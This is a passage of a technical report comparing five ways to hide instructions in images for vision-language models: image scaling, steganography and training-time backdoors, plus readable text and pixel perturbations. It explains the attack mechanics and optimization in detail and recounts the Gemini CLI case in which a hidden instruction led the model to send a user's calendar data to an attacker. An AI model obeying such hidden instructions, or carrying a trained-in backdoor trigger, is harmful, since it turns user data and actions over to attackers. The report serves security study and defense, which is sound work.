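# Five ways to hide instructions in images: stealth, transferability, detectability and robustness compared

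## Visual injection and the four measures used to compare it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to describe photographs, read invoices and operate websites from screenshots. Visual injection means using an image to make such a model follow an attacker's instruction or produce an output the attacker chose. That instruction or output is called the payload. The five basic methods are image scaling, steganography, training-time backdoors, readable text and optimized pixel perturbations. All five alter the input image, and training-time backdoors also alter the model.

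Visual injection is a form of prompt injection, in which untrusted input competes with the instructions a model should follow. Text injection requires access to a text channel, such as the user's prompt, a retrieved document or the system's stored memory. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that visual injection does not require this access, because an attacker can place the payload in the surroundings that a camera records.

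In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harmless injection, writing text into ordinary photographs to tell the model to ignore the objects in the picture and output "XXX". A model given a photo of a dog, a ball and some grass, with no question attached, will normally describe them, but it answers "XXX" if the injection works.

### Why a picture can carry an instruction

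A language model works on tokens, units of input that it represents as lists of numbers. A vision-language model also converts images into tokens, and the same layers process them together with the user's words. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) examines how four such models read. The researchers printed random English words on photographs, asked the models to transcribe them, and looked for the attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that supplied the printed word. When they disabled the top tenth of these heads, the models could no longer transcribe the words. When they applied the same heads to a bird's wing in an image, one model produced the word "feathers". They found that image tokens already held word-like information when they entered the language model.

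The heads that read pictures also overlap heavily with the heads that copy words from ordinary text. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, ranked the two groups separately in the small model Qwen2-VL-2B and found that their top 20s shared 13 to 17 heads, depending on whether the picture showed running text, tables or formulas. Removing the top 20 text-copying heads raised the error in transcribing images of running text from 0.11 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The overlap is incomplete, but it suggests that the language model processes a sentence in a photograph through much the same mechanism as a typed one.

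Developers try to train models to read a sentence without necessarily obeying it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a chain of command in which an instruction's authority depends on its source. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of the specification, under which a model should by default treat instructions inside images and other multimodal data as information, not as orders. However, a model has to learn this distinction and may apply it inconsistently. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Jain, Arık and Thakur trace injection to the same ability to follow instructions that makes the models useful.

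Some payloads, such as perturbations and backdoors, can push a model toward a chosen output without any readable text in the image.

### From uploaded file to language model

Between the upload and the answer an image passes through several stages, and most of the five methods exploit one stage in particular.

The first is decoding, in which software unpacks a PNG or JPEG file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The file's other contents may not be passed on. OpenAI states that its models do not process file names or metadata, and Anthropic's *Vision* states the same about metadata, so an instruction typed into a photo's caption field does not reach either company's models by this route. Steganography works at this level by hiding the payload as data in tiny changes to the pixel values, or to the numbers from which a decoder reconstructs them. It succeeds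 only if a later step recovers that data.

The service next resizes the image by computing the pixels of a smaller version from those of the original, which is known as resampling. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule for Claude, which limits both the longest side and the number of 28-pixel squares needed to cover the image. On the standard tier, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 squares. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels is within the first limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 squares, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1,307 and then adds a thin strip of blank padding. Image scaling attacks exploit this stage by using a picture that shows the payload only after it is shrunk.

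Companies handle image size quite differently. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra by default keeps an image at its original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. Its "high" setting would reduce a 2,048 × 2,048 image to 1,600 × 1,600. For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists settings that allot an image roughly 280 to 2,240 tokens. Developers who use Claude can have the service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. The application around a model may also resize or compress an image before the model's own pipeline receives it, and outsiders often cannot check whether this has happened.

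Some systems then cut the image into tiles. Early models such as LLaVA 1.5 shrank every image to one fixed size, as *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) recounts. Later ones kept more detail by processing separate crops alongside a small overview, and native-resolution models have since dropped the fixed size and let the number of tokens vary. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) favors the native approach, arguing that tiling can disrupt an image's global structure. Tiling can also interfere with the five methods, though none depends on it. In the usual design, described in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025), the encoder processes each tile separately, so it treats a word or pattern that crosses a border as two unconnected pieces.

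Within a tile, or within the whole image if there are no tiles, the system divides the pixels into small square patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. Most designs then merge neighboring patches to save computation. For a tile of H × W pixels, patches P pixels wide and a reduction by a factor of D in each direction, the number of visual tokens is

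N = HW / (D²P²).

The model in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) uses 512-pixel tiles, 16-pixel patches and a reduction factor of 2, which gives 256 tokens per tile. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 3 also produces 256 tokens, but does so by splitting an 896-pixel square into 4,096 patches of 14 pixels and averaging them, so that each token covers 56 × 56 pixels.

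Optimized perturbations target the encoder. The attacker calculates many small changes to the pixel values that together move the encoder's output toward the encoding of another image or text, while changing the picture little.

Finally, a connecting layer converts the encoder's output into the language model's format, and the model receives it along with the user's question. Attacks that use readable text take effect at this stage. The attacker writes the payload in the image, in large or faint letters, and relies on the model to read it and comply. The letters must still be legible to the model after every earlier stage.

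A training-time backdoor has no single place in this sequence. Before anyone uploads an image, the attacker trains some part of the model to link a trigger, such as a small pattern, to a chosen output. The model behaves normally until it receives an image containing the trigger.

### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

The weakest attacker controls only one image. The user downloads or photographs it and asks a question that the attacker cannot foresee. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for a scaling attack, in which the attacker cannot control the user's prompt, the system's instructions, the model or its resizing steps. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires a perturbation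 attack, in its definition, to produce the target output whatever the user asks.

An attack is much easier when the attacker also controls the user's text. This is normal in jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its safety rules. Some of the attacks that Jain and colleagues survey optimize the image and the wording together. An experiment that fixes in advance a question that suits the attack gives the attacker part of the same advantage.

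To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the training data or the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who slip altered image-text pairs into training sets. They also describe attacks on a vision encoder that other developers reuse, which spread the backdoor to many products without any change to their language models.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The gradients show in which direction to nudge each pixel to bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as is true for most users of a commercial service. Some cases fall in between, such as a closed product that contains a known open encoder. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate,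 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 partial access and 9 a mixture.

A black-box attacker who needs gradients can compute them on a surrogate model, an open model used to develop the attack before trying it on the closed target. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes the popularity of this approach to the fact that it takes little computation and to the similar structure of most vision-language models. Ding and colleagues, for example, compute their perturbations on three open encoders and then submit the images to commercial models.

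Control and knowledge can come in any combination. An attacker with full white-box access may be able to alter only one image, while an attacker who poisons a public dataset may not know which model will train on it.

### Success rate and the four measures

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but their definitions of success vary widely. Even a high rate is of little use to an attacker if the user spots the hidden instructions or the service's compression erases them. This report therefore also compares the five methods on stealth, transferability, detectability and robustness.

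**Stealth** is how hard it is for a person looking at the image to notice the manipulation. The direct way to measure it is to ask people, but many papers rely on arithmetic instead. One common figure is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. With a budget of 16, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Another is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares the altered image with the original in decibels:

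PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change in pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match, though not necessarily a stealthier image. Changing every value by 16 gives about 24 decibels. Writing a caption that covers one percent of the picture and changes the values there by 100 gives about 28, a better score for words that anyone could read.

**Detectability** is how reliably software flags the image at a stated false-alarm rate. That rate matters because almost all uploads are innocent. On a service that receives a million images a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images would stop about 10,000 of them daily. For a backdoor, the software can examine the altered model as well as the image.

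Software can detect some hidden instructions that people cannot see, as scaling attacks show. Suppose a photo of woven fabric shows no words at full size, but a sentence appears when the photo shrinks. A person looking at the original would notice nothing, but a program can make the reduced copy, have a model describe both versions and flag the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on this principle. They do not claim that their images are invisible to people, since they tested only what models recovered. Conversely, an instruction on a printed sign in a street photo is visible to anyone but hard to filter automatically, because a filter that blocked every picture containing words would also block menus and road signs.

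**Transferability** is how well an attack built on one model works on others. A fair test uses separate models to build and evaluate the attack. Zhao and colleagues selected training images with an open surrogate model and froze the final set before sending anything to the target models, so the targets' outputs could not influence the selection.

**Robustness to transforms** is how much of an attack's effect survives resizing, compression, blur, rotation and similar operations. These can damage even ordinary text. Anthropic warns developers that heavy JPEG compression can make words hard to read, and OpenAI warns that its models may misread rotated text. Image scaling is the exception because it works only when the image is resized. Its robustness depends on how many target sizes and resampling methods reveal the payload.

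It is easy to confuse these last two measures in an experiment, because changing the model often changes the resizing too. Claude models on the standard tier receive a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot at 1,456 × 819 pixels, while newer models on the high-resolution tier receive it at full size. If an attack works on one and fails on the other, the cause may be the resizing rather than the model. An experimenter can rule that out by sending images small enough that neither service resizes them, but this would also remove the step that a scaling attack exploits.

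## The case for image scaling

Proponents of image scaling claim that the model receives a different picture from the one the user checked, so the model can read a payload that is absent from the user's version. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack with a photograph that people saw as a sheep and classifiers labeled as a wolf.

The attack also takes place before any neural network sees the image, so it does not have to exploit a weakness in a particular model. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) points out that it would succeed even against a model immune to adversarial perturbations, because the shrunken copy can be a normal picture of whatever the attacker chose. In visual injection, that picture can be a line of clear text.

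### How a few pixels decide the smaller image

When a service shrinks an image from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 256 × 256, each pixel in the small copy stands for a 4 × 4 block of the original. Nearest-neighbor resampling, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15, so it uses 6.25% of the original. An attacker who changes only those 65,536 pixels controls the entire small copy. At full size, the changes are scattered dots, which are easy to miss in a busy photograph.

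Area averaging gives each of the 16 pixels in the block a weight of 1/16. Turning one pixel from black to white, the largest change possible, raises the average by only 255/16, or about 16. To raise the average by 100, the attacker must raise the pixels by 100 on average, which makes the hidden picture visible at full size too.

Changing one pixel in 16 by 100 gives a PSNR of about 20 decibels, while changing every pixel by 100 gives about 8. If the original is twice as large on each side, nearest-neighbor resampling reads only one pixel in 64, and changing just those pixels by 100 gives about 26 decibels. Quiring and colleagues regard values above 25 as a strong match and count an attack below 15 as a failure.

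Other resampling methods average over a window of pixels, and the width of that window decides how exposed they are. Quiring and colleagues bound the share r of original pixels that influence the result:

r ≤ (σₕσᵥ) / (βₕβᵥ),

where β is the factor by which a side shrinks, σ is the width of the window in pixels, and the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. With β = 4, a window one pixel wide gives the 1/16 above, a window of two gives a quarter, and a window of four takes in every pixel.

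The attacker can increase β by uploading a larger image, and the share of pixels that affect the scaled image falls with the square of β. The developer controls σ by choosing the software. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues inspected, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window fixed for several common methods, so a large enough image always left some pixels unread. Pillow widened the window in step with β for every method except nearest-neighbor. All three libraries widened it this way for area averaging.

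The underlying effect is called aliasing in signal processing. Samples can represent a pattern faithfully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest detail. With fewer, a fine pattern and a coarse one can produce identical samples. A scaling attack deliberately adds fine detail that turns into a different picture when sampled at the exact rate the service uses.

### The attacker's optimization problem

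The attacker starts with a full-size source image S, which the user should see, and a small target image T, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change Δ to the source that makes it shrink to the target:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of S + Δ between 0 and 255. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The constraint allows no pixel in the shrunken copy to differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε.

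Common resizing methods compute each output pixel as a fixed weighted sum of input pixels. This makes the attacker's optimization problem convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution or establish that none exists. An attacker who optimizes a perturbation against a neural network has no such guarantee. The same regularity also helps the defender. Quiring and colleagues say it is why their defenses worked, and they call successful defenses rare in this field.

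The attacker needs to know the size of the small copy and the resampling method, but neither is hard to discover. Xiao and colleagues considered 100 possible sizes, two libraries and three methods, or 600 combinations, and covered them with 150 test images, each showing different objects under different settings. They identified the service's settings from the labels it returned.

Image-scaling attacks were better at reaching their target than at hiding the manipulation. When Quiring and colleagues attacked the nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic methods in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, the shrunken copy passed for the target every time, except with Pillow's bilinear method, where the rate was 87%. They also showed attack images to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most of the images went unnoticed once each side shrank more than fivefold. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods,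 the participants always spotted the hidden picture. The researchers also designed two attacks for area averaging. Both reached the target in every case, but they largely overwrote the source image, with average PSNRs of 8.6 and 6.7 decibels.

How well the attack stays hidden also depends on the size and brightness of the images. If the original is only slightly larger than the scaled copy, it has too few unread pixels to conceal the target image. Xiao and colleagues add that hiding a dark target in a white source leaves visible dots even when the solver finds a solution.

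### From image classifiers to Gemini

Xiao and colleagues tried the attack on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. They altered 935 photographs of things other than sheep so that each would shrink to a picture of a sheep. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident label for all of them. Azure tagged more than 60% as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. When the researchers reported the problem, the three Chinese companies confirmed it and began working on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

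The following year, Quiring and colleagues explained why the attack worked and proposed defenses, including filters that rebuild the vulnerable pixels from their neighbors. Their tests covered attacks on the resizer alone. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) treated the resizer and the model behind it as a single system in which both are targets. Image scaling can also hide backdoor triggers in training data, because an image can pass human review at full size and reveal the trigger only when the training software shrinks it.

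In all this earlier work, the payload was a picture and the harm was a wrong label or a corrupted training set. In August 2025 the security consultancy Trail of Bits used the method to deliver written instructions to AI assistants. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes its attack on the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The user uploads an image that looks harmless and sees no preview of the smaller version. When the tool shrinks the image, an instruction appears, and the model follows it by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

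The theft depended partly on how the researchers had connected the Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications. They used Zapier's default configuration, which set the CLI to approve every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits also demonstrated scaling attacks on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. The researchers first had to work out how each system resized images, because libraries implement even the same method differently.

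Google did not accept that this was a security flaw in its product. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, an investors' news summary, the company acknowledged the research but said the attack required users to override the default safety settings. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, because Trail of Bits used Zapier's defaults and Google was referring to its own. But Google's response addresses the unauthorized action more than the hidden text. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size image while the model processed the smaller one, and stricter approval settings would not correct that mismatch. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Genspark.

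Trail of Bits showed that the attack can work on real products but did not report how often it succeeds. Two later studies tried to measure the success rate.

### Chameleon's success rates

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, replaced the one-off calculation with trial and error. Their program adds random noise to a large image, submits it to the model, scores the response, then adjusts the noise and tries again. The score rises if the attack succeeds and falls with visible change and low model confidence. One version uses hill climbing, which keeps an adjustment only if the score improves. The other uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of candidates.

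The reported success rates are high, at 87 of 100 trials for hill climbing and 91 of 100 for the genetic algorithm. The difference is too small to rank the two. All the trials used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 20 images, some with distortion that a viewer might notice.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, which does not match either result in the body. The abstract compares this with 32.1% for static attacks, which do not adapt to the model's responses, but no results table contains such a baseline. The paper provides no data to support its claim that the attack cut accuracy in multi-step tasks by over 45%. The number of queries the attack needs is unclear, because the algorithm as written queries the model once per round, yet the paper reports an average of 23.4 rounds and 12.5 queries for hill climbing.

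A more basic problem is that Zeeshan and Satti do not report what happens when the model receives the same images at full size, which makes *Chameleon* weak evidence for image scaling in particular. Their search never specifies a target picture that should appear in the small copy, and their measure of manipulated decisions, which gives the same 87% and 91%, counts any unintended classification or response. The noise may therefore have disturbed the model at any size, as an ordinary perturbation would. Success rates were similar across three resampling methods, at 86% to 92%. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack generalizes, but similar rates would also be expected if the resizing hardly mattered.

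### SISS and the two-view test

Zhao and colleagues built the missing comparison into their definition of success. Their method, SISS (short for scale-induced semantic shift), produces images of 512 × 512 pixels. The target model describes each image at full size and again after a reduction to 64 × 64, and both times the researchers ask it what text it can see. The attack succeeds only if the model fails to recover the payload from the large version and does recover it from the small one. In symbols, with b = 1 when the model recovers the payload,

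success = (b₅₁₂ = 0) and (b₆₄ = 1).

A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, makes the decision by comparing the description with the payload, without seeing the image.

SISS uses an image generator to create a detailed scene, such as a wicker basket or a snowy forest, whose broad areas of light and dark follow the shapes of the hidden text's letters. Unlike the earlier attacks, it does not calculate which pixels the resizer will read. At full size, the scene's texture obscures the letters. Shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters. Area averaging, which defeats the older attack, therefore helps little against SISS. When Zhao and colleagues applied it as a defense in a separate test of 100 images, the attack's success rate went from 68% to 67%.

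To improve the generator, the researchers produced 5,000 candidates at a time, kept those that passed the two-view test on an open surrogate model, and trained the generator further on them. The share that passed rose from 30% in the initial batch to 65% two rounds later. A fourth round of training made the attack less effective on every target model, probably because the generator had become too specialized.

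The final test paired 30 payloads with 10 scenes, for 300 cases, and used four closed commercial models. The third-round generator succeeded in 58.75% of attempts on average. An existing generator that can embed text-like patterns in scenes reached 41.08% without this training, so a large part of the effect does not depend on the training.

These rates measure how often models read the message when asked directly about text. They do not measure whether a model would obey it, and in a trial with web agents, the images rarely changed what the agents did.

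### What happens when images stay large

Zhao and colleagues then shrank the same 300 images less severely. Success fell sharply:

| Size of the small copy | Reduction per side | Average success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

The researchers conclude that SISS works mainly under aggressive reduction, and they describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test rather than an estimate of what commercial models receive. The sweep is limited because the generator had learned from images that worked at 64 pixels, and because the originals were always 512 pixels wide, so the reduction factor and the final size changed together. An attacker who trained a generator for a 224-pixel copy of a much larger picture, which Zhao and colleagues did not try, might do better than 6.85%.

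Current services often don't shrink an image of this size. Under the rule for Claude's standard tier, a 512 × 512 pixel image takes up 19 × 19 = 361 squares, which is below the limit of 1,568, so it isn't shrunk. GPT-6 Astra's default setting would not shrink it either. The model then receives the same version the user sees, and a SISS image counts as successful only if the model does not recover its message at that size.

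The older pixel-by-pixel attack fails for the same reason. Without a reduction, β equals 1 and every pixel is used, which leaves nowhere to hide a second picture. Shrinking images only to a fairly large size also makes the attack harder. If a service reduces the longer side to 1,500 pixels, a fivefold reduction requires an original 7,500 pixels long. A limit on upload dimensions can rule that out, and Trail of Bits recommends such a limit in place of downscaling. Where a system must resize, the firm advises showing users the exact image that the model will receive, including in command-line tools. It also recommends never letting text in an image trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

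The remaining exposure is mostly in the software around the model. A phone application may use a fixed input size, and Trail of Bits suspects that this makes mobile devices more vulnerable. Larger images also take more tokens to process, so developers can save money by shrinking them first. Doing so can reopen the gap between what the user sees and what the model receives, even if the model would have accepted the original.

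## The case for steganography

Steganography could hide a whole sentence in an ordinary photograph through pixel changes too small for the user to see at any size. It would work without the service shrinking the image, which a scaling attack requires, and the image would contain no letters.

There is good evidence that steganography can hide a payload without visibly changing the image. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 learned hiding methods and found that keeping the image visually unchanged was easier than recovering the payload intact. Neither result shows that a vision-language model can read the payload, and the main evidence that it can comes from a single paper.

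### Three ways to hide data in pixels

The simplest method replaces least significant bits. A computer stores each color value from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits, and the last digit, the least significant bit, is worth only 1. The hiding program converts the payload to bits and writes them into the last digits of chosen color values. To store a 1 in the value 120, which is 01111000 in binary, it changes the value to 121. To store a 0, it leaves the value alone. The recipient reads the last digits in the same order and converts them back to characters. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues built a version in which a password determines which values hold the bits and in what order, so the recipient needs the password too.

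A color image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values. If each value stores one bit in its last binary digit, the image can hold more than 390,000 characters at eight bits each. An instruction of 100 characters needs 800 bits, and about half of the values used will already end in the right digit. Hiding the instruction changes the other 400 or so by 1, which gives a PSNR of about 87 decibels. Using the last digit of every value in the image still gives about 51 decibels.

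The second method alters frequency coefficients. The program divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. A coefficient is the amount of one pattern in the mixture. For a block B, the discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes it as

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ B(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16],

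where x and y run from 0 to 7, u and v count the half-waves across and down the block, and C is 1/√2 for an index of 0 and 1 otherwise.

Yocam and colleagues store one bit per block by moving a middle-frequency coefficient to an even or an odd multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 47 would become 40 for one bit value and 50 for the other. Converting the block back to pixels spreads this small change over all 64 of them. The same image now holds 16,384 bits, or about 2,000 characters, which is far less than before. But JPEG compression rounds these same coefficients, so a program can choose changes that are more likely to survive it.

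The third method lets neural networks invent the code. An encoder network takes an ordinary image and a secret and produces an altered image, while a decoder network receives only the altered image and tries to reconstruct the secret. Training adjusts both networks together to minimize

L = λ₁ · d(original, altered) + λ₂ · d(secret, recovered),

where d measures the difference between two items and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between stealth and accurate recovery. The secret can be text or a full-size color picture. In *Your Secrets Are Showing*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 11 models that hide one picture inside another and measured average PSNRs of about 37 to 51 decibels.

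### The missing decoder

All three methods produce a code that only a matching decoder can read, and a vision encoder is not one. For example, the letter H is 01001000 in the usual character code. Bit-level hiding stores its eight digits as the last bits of eight color values, and nothing in the picture resembles an H. To read it, the model would have to inspect the right values in the right order and group the digits into characters. Vision encoders are trained on pictures and their descriptions, and because the last bits are mostly noise in ordinary photographs, this training does little to make an encoder track them.

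Liu and colleagues provide the closest experimental support for this objection. They found that DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, could not pick the hidden picture out of a large gallery when given the altered image. When they passed the altered images through a decoder first, DINOv3's first choice was correct in 0.6% to 65% of cases on one photo collection, depending on which model had hidden the picture. The altered images contained the information, but DINOv3 could use it only after decoding. The experiment does not directly test hidden instructions, because DINOv3 has no language model attached and the secrets were pictures.

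The same study also provides some evidence for steganography. The decoder came from a hiding model called HiNet and had not been trained on images from the other ten models, yet it revealed much of what they hid. Most of the models had hidden their secrets in similar fine-grained patterns. Even a decoder built from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, recovered faint traces, so an ordinary vision network can learn to read some hidden data. But these networks were trained on altered images paired with the correct secrets, and there is no sign that developers train vision encoders this way.

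A vision encoder may also discard the detail that a hidden payload depends on. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct document pages from a model's visual tokens, then tried to read five-character codes printed on the pages. They recovered none of 48 codes from Qwen3-VL, InternVL or LLaVA-1.5, which have conventional vision encoders. They recovered 42 from Gemma 4 and 46 from Fuyu, which both pass image patches almost directly to the language model. These codes were plainly visible, and a change of 1 in a color value is much fainter than a printed letter. Models without a vision encoder might let more of a hidden payload through, but the language model would still have to decode it.

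Models can still read some text that people miss. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew a harmless sentence over a phone screen at 2% opacity, and six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials. At that opacity, black letters on white change the pixel values by only about 5, but the changes still form letters, so the model can perceive the sentence in the same way as bolder text. The changes that encode hidden bits don't form letters, so some component has to extract the message before the model can read it. If a system runs a decoding tool on incoming images, the tool passes the payload to the model as ordinary text.

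### Pathade's experiment

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, July 2025) claims that no such tool is necessary. It proposes that vision encoders can extract hidden instructions by accident during normal processing and that the language model may then follow them.

The experiment tested three commercial models (GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro Vision) and five open ones (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4). Pathade wrote 200 prompts, of which 160 were meant to extract information, change the model's behavior, manipulate its content or bypass its safety rules. The other 40 were benign controls. An attempt counted as a success if keyword matching and similarity of meaning gave clear evidence in the output that the model had processed the hidden prompt.

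Pathade tested the three hiding methods separately and in combination. The combined method succeeded 24.3% of the time overall, compared with 31.8% for learned hiding alone, 22.7% for frequency hiding and 18.9% for bit-level hiding. Success rates were lower on the commercial models (14.8% to 18.3%) than on the open models with a listed result (28.4% to 36.8%). The benign controls produced false positives in 2.1% of cases.

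Success fell steeply as the hidden prompt grew longer:

| Length of hidden prompt | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| 5–10 tokens | 31.2% |
| 11–15 tokens | 29.8% |
| 16–20 tokens | 22.1% |
| 21–25 tokens | 15.7% |
| 26–30 tokens | 9.4% |

If these figures are right, the attack is serious. Ten tokens are enough for a simple command, and an attacker who can distribute many images does not need each one to work. The altered images had an average PSNR of 38.4 decibels, so few users would have reason to suspect them.

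### Problems with the results

Pathade says that the combined method improves on the individual ones and attributes this to "synergistic effects", but its 24.3% rate is well below the 31.8% for learned hiding alone and almost exactly the average of the three separate rates (24.5%). By these figures, an attacker would do better using only learned hiding.

The combined method's design raises further doubts. It splits the prompt into three parts, hides each in its own copy of the image by a different method, and blends the copies in a weighted average. The model would have to decode all three parts and join them. Blending also damages the bit-level part, because Pathade's recommended weights for that copy are all below one half. A change of 1 in a pixel value therefore shrinks to less than 0.5 and can vanish when the program rounds to whole numbers.

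Bit-level hiding on its own is no easier to explain. Pathade's program uses a secret key to choose which pixels hold the payload, and the target model does not have the key. Pathade argues that a change in one patch can spread through the vision encoder and affect the whole representation. Any change to the pixels can do this, and it does not explain how the model recovers a particular sentence from scattered bits.

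Learned hiding has a more plausible explanation. Pathade says it benefited from training against the target model's features. Such training could produce patterns that, like optimized perturbations, push the model directly toward an output with no message to decode, which wouldn't be steganography in the usual sense. It would also require access to the model's internals, but the paper describes a black-box attack and doesn't explain where the features came from for the three commercial models.

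It is also hard to attribute the drop with longer messages to limited room in the image, as the paper does. Thirty tokens of English come to roughly 120 characters, or 960 bits. Even the smallest test images, at 256 × 256 pixels, have 196,608 color values, each of which can store one bit in its last binary digit. The limit may be real for learned hiding, where longer messages are harder to conceal and recover, but it cannot apply to steganography in general.

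Several basic counts are inconsistent or incomplete:

- The abstract refers to 12 datasets, but the text lists six.
- The paper gives success rates for seven of the eight models and omits the smaller LLaVA-1.5. The seven average 25.8%. If all eight counted equally toward the overall 24.3%, the missing model would have scored about 14%, less than half the 34.7% of its larger version and lower than any commercial model.
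- The test of prompt length used 50 prompts in each of five groups, or 250 in all, although the prompt set contains 200.
- The human study showed participants 200 pairs of images according to one passage and 1,000 according to another.

The statistics of the human study also conflict. The 150 participants identified altered images with 54.2% accuracy (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 57.0%). The interval excludes the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference from chance is statistically significant. Pathade reports a p-value of 0.089 and concludes that the difference is not significant, but the interval implies a p-value of about 0.003. The participants were still wrong nearly half the time, so the images may well be hard to spot, but the paper's test does not show that people were guessing.

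Any one of these could be a writing error, but together with the lack of a plausible decoding mechanism, they make the 24.3% figure too unreliable to use as an estimate of risk. The same caution applies to Pathade's comparison with other attacks, in which hidden prompts outperform visible text.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication. Later papers cite the result without retesting it. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash et al., 2026) says that Pathade "demonstrated" that models could read and execute hidden prompts. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) lists Pathade's paper as related work, but in its own experiments a separate program decodes the hidden data before the language model receives it. Yocam and colleagues refer to success rates of 24–32% against production models. That range matches Pathade's overall and learned-hiding figures,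 but Pathade reports only 14.8–18.3% for commercial models.

Replication should not be difficult in principle, since anyone can use the open models with the highest reported rates. But the paper links to no code, so another researcher would have to rebuild the hiding programs from its description. A convincing test would also need to use the same program to hide the same number of scrambled bits in the same images, a control Pathade does not report. If the model followed the real payload and ignored the scrambled one, it would have to be reading the message. If both changed its answers equally often, the cause would be the disturbance to the pixels.

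## The case for training-time backdoors

An ordinary vision-language model has no decoder for steganography, but an attacker who can influence its training can teach it to respond to a trigger pattern. The image then does not have to contain the payload.

Proponents argue that the attacker has to do the work only once, because after the poisoned training the trigger works on almost any image. They add that the model still does well on ordinary accuracy tests, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Experiments on open models largely support these claims, but they provide much less evidence about how an attacker would get poisoned material into someone else's model.

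### From a sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced training-time backdoors to neural networks. In one example, a road-sign classifier mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. On signs without a sticky note, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

A training-time backdoor can affect a victim who pays an outside company to train a model or one who downloads a finished model and adapts it. Either may test the model on private images before accepting it, but those images do not contain the trigger, so the model passes.

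An attacker could build a backdoor from two networks. One would classify road signs, and the other would detect only the sticker and override the first network's output when the sticker was present. The customer would notice an extra network, so the attacker has to train a single network to do both jobs.

### How poisoning works

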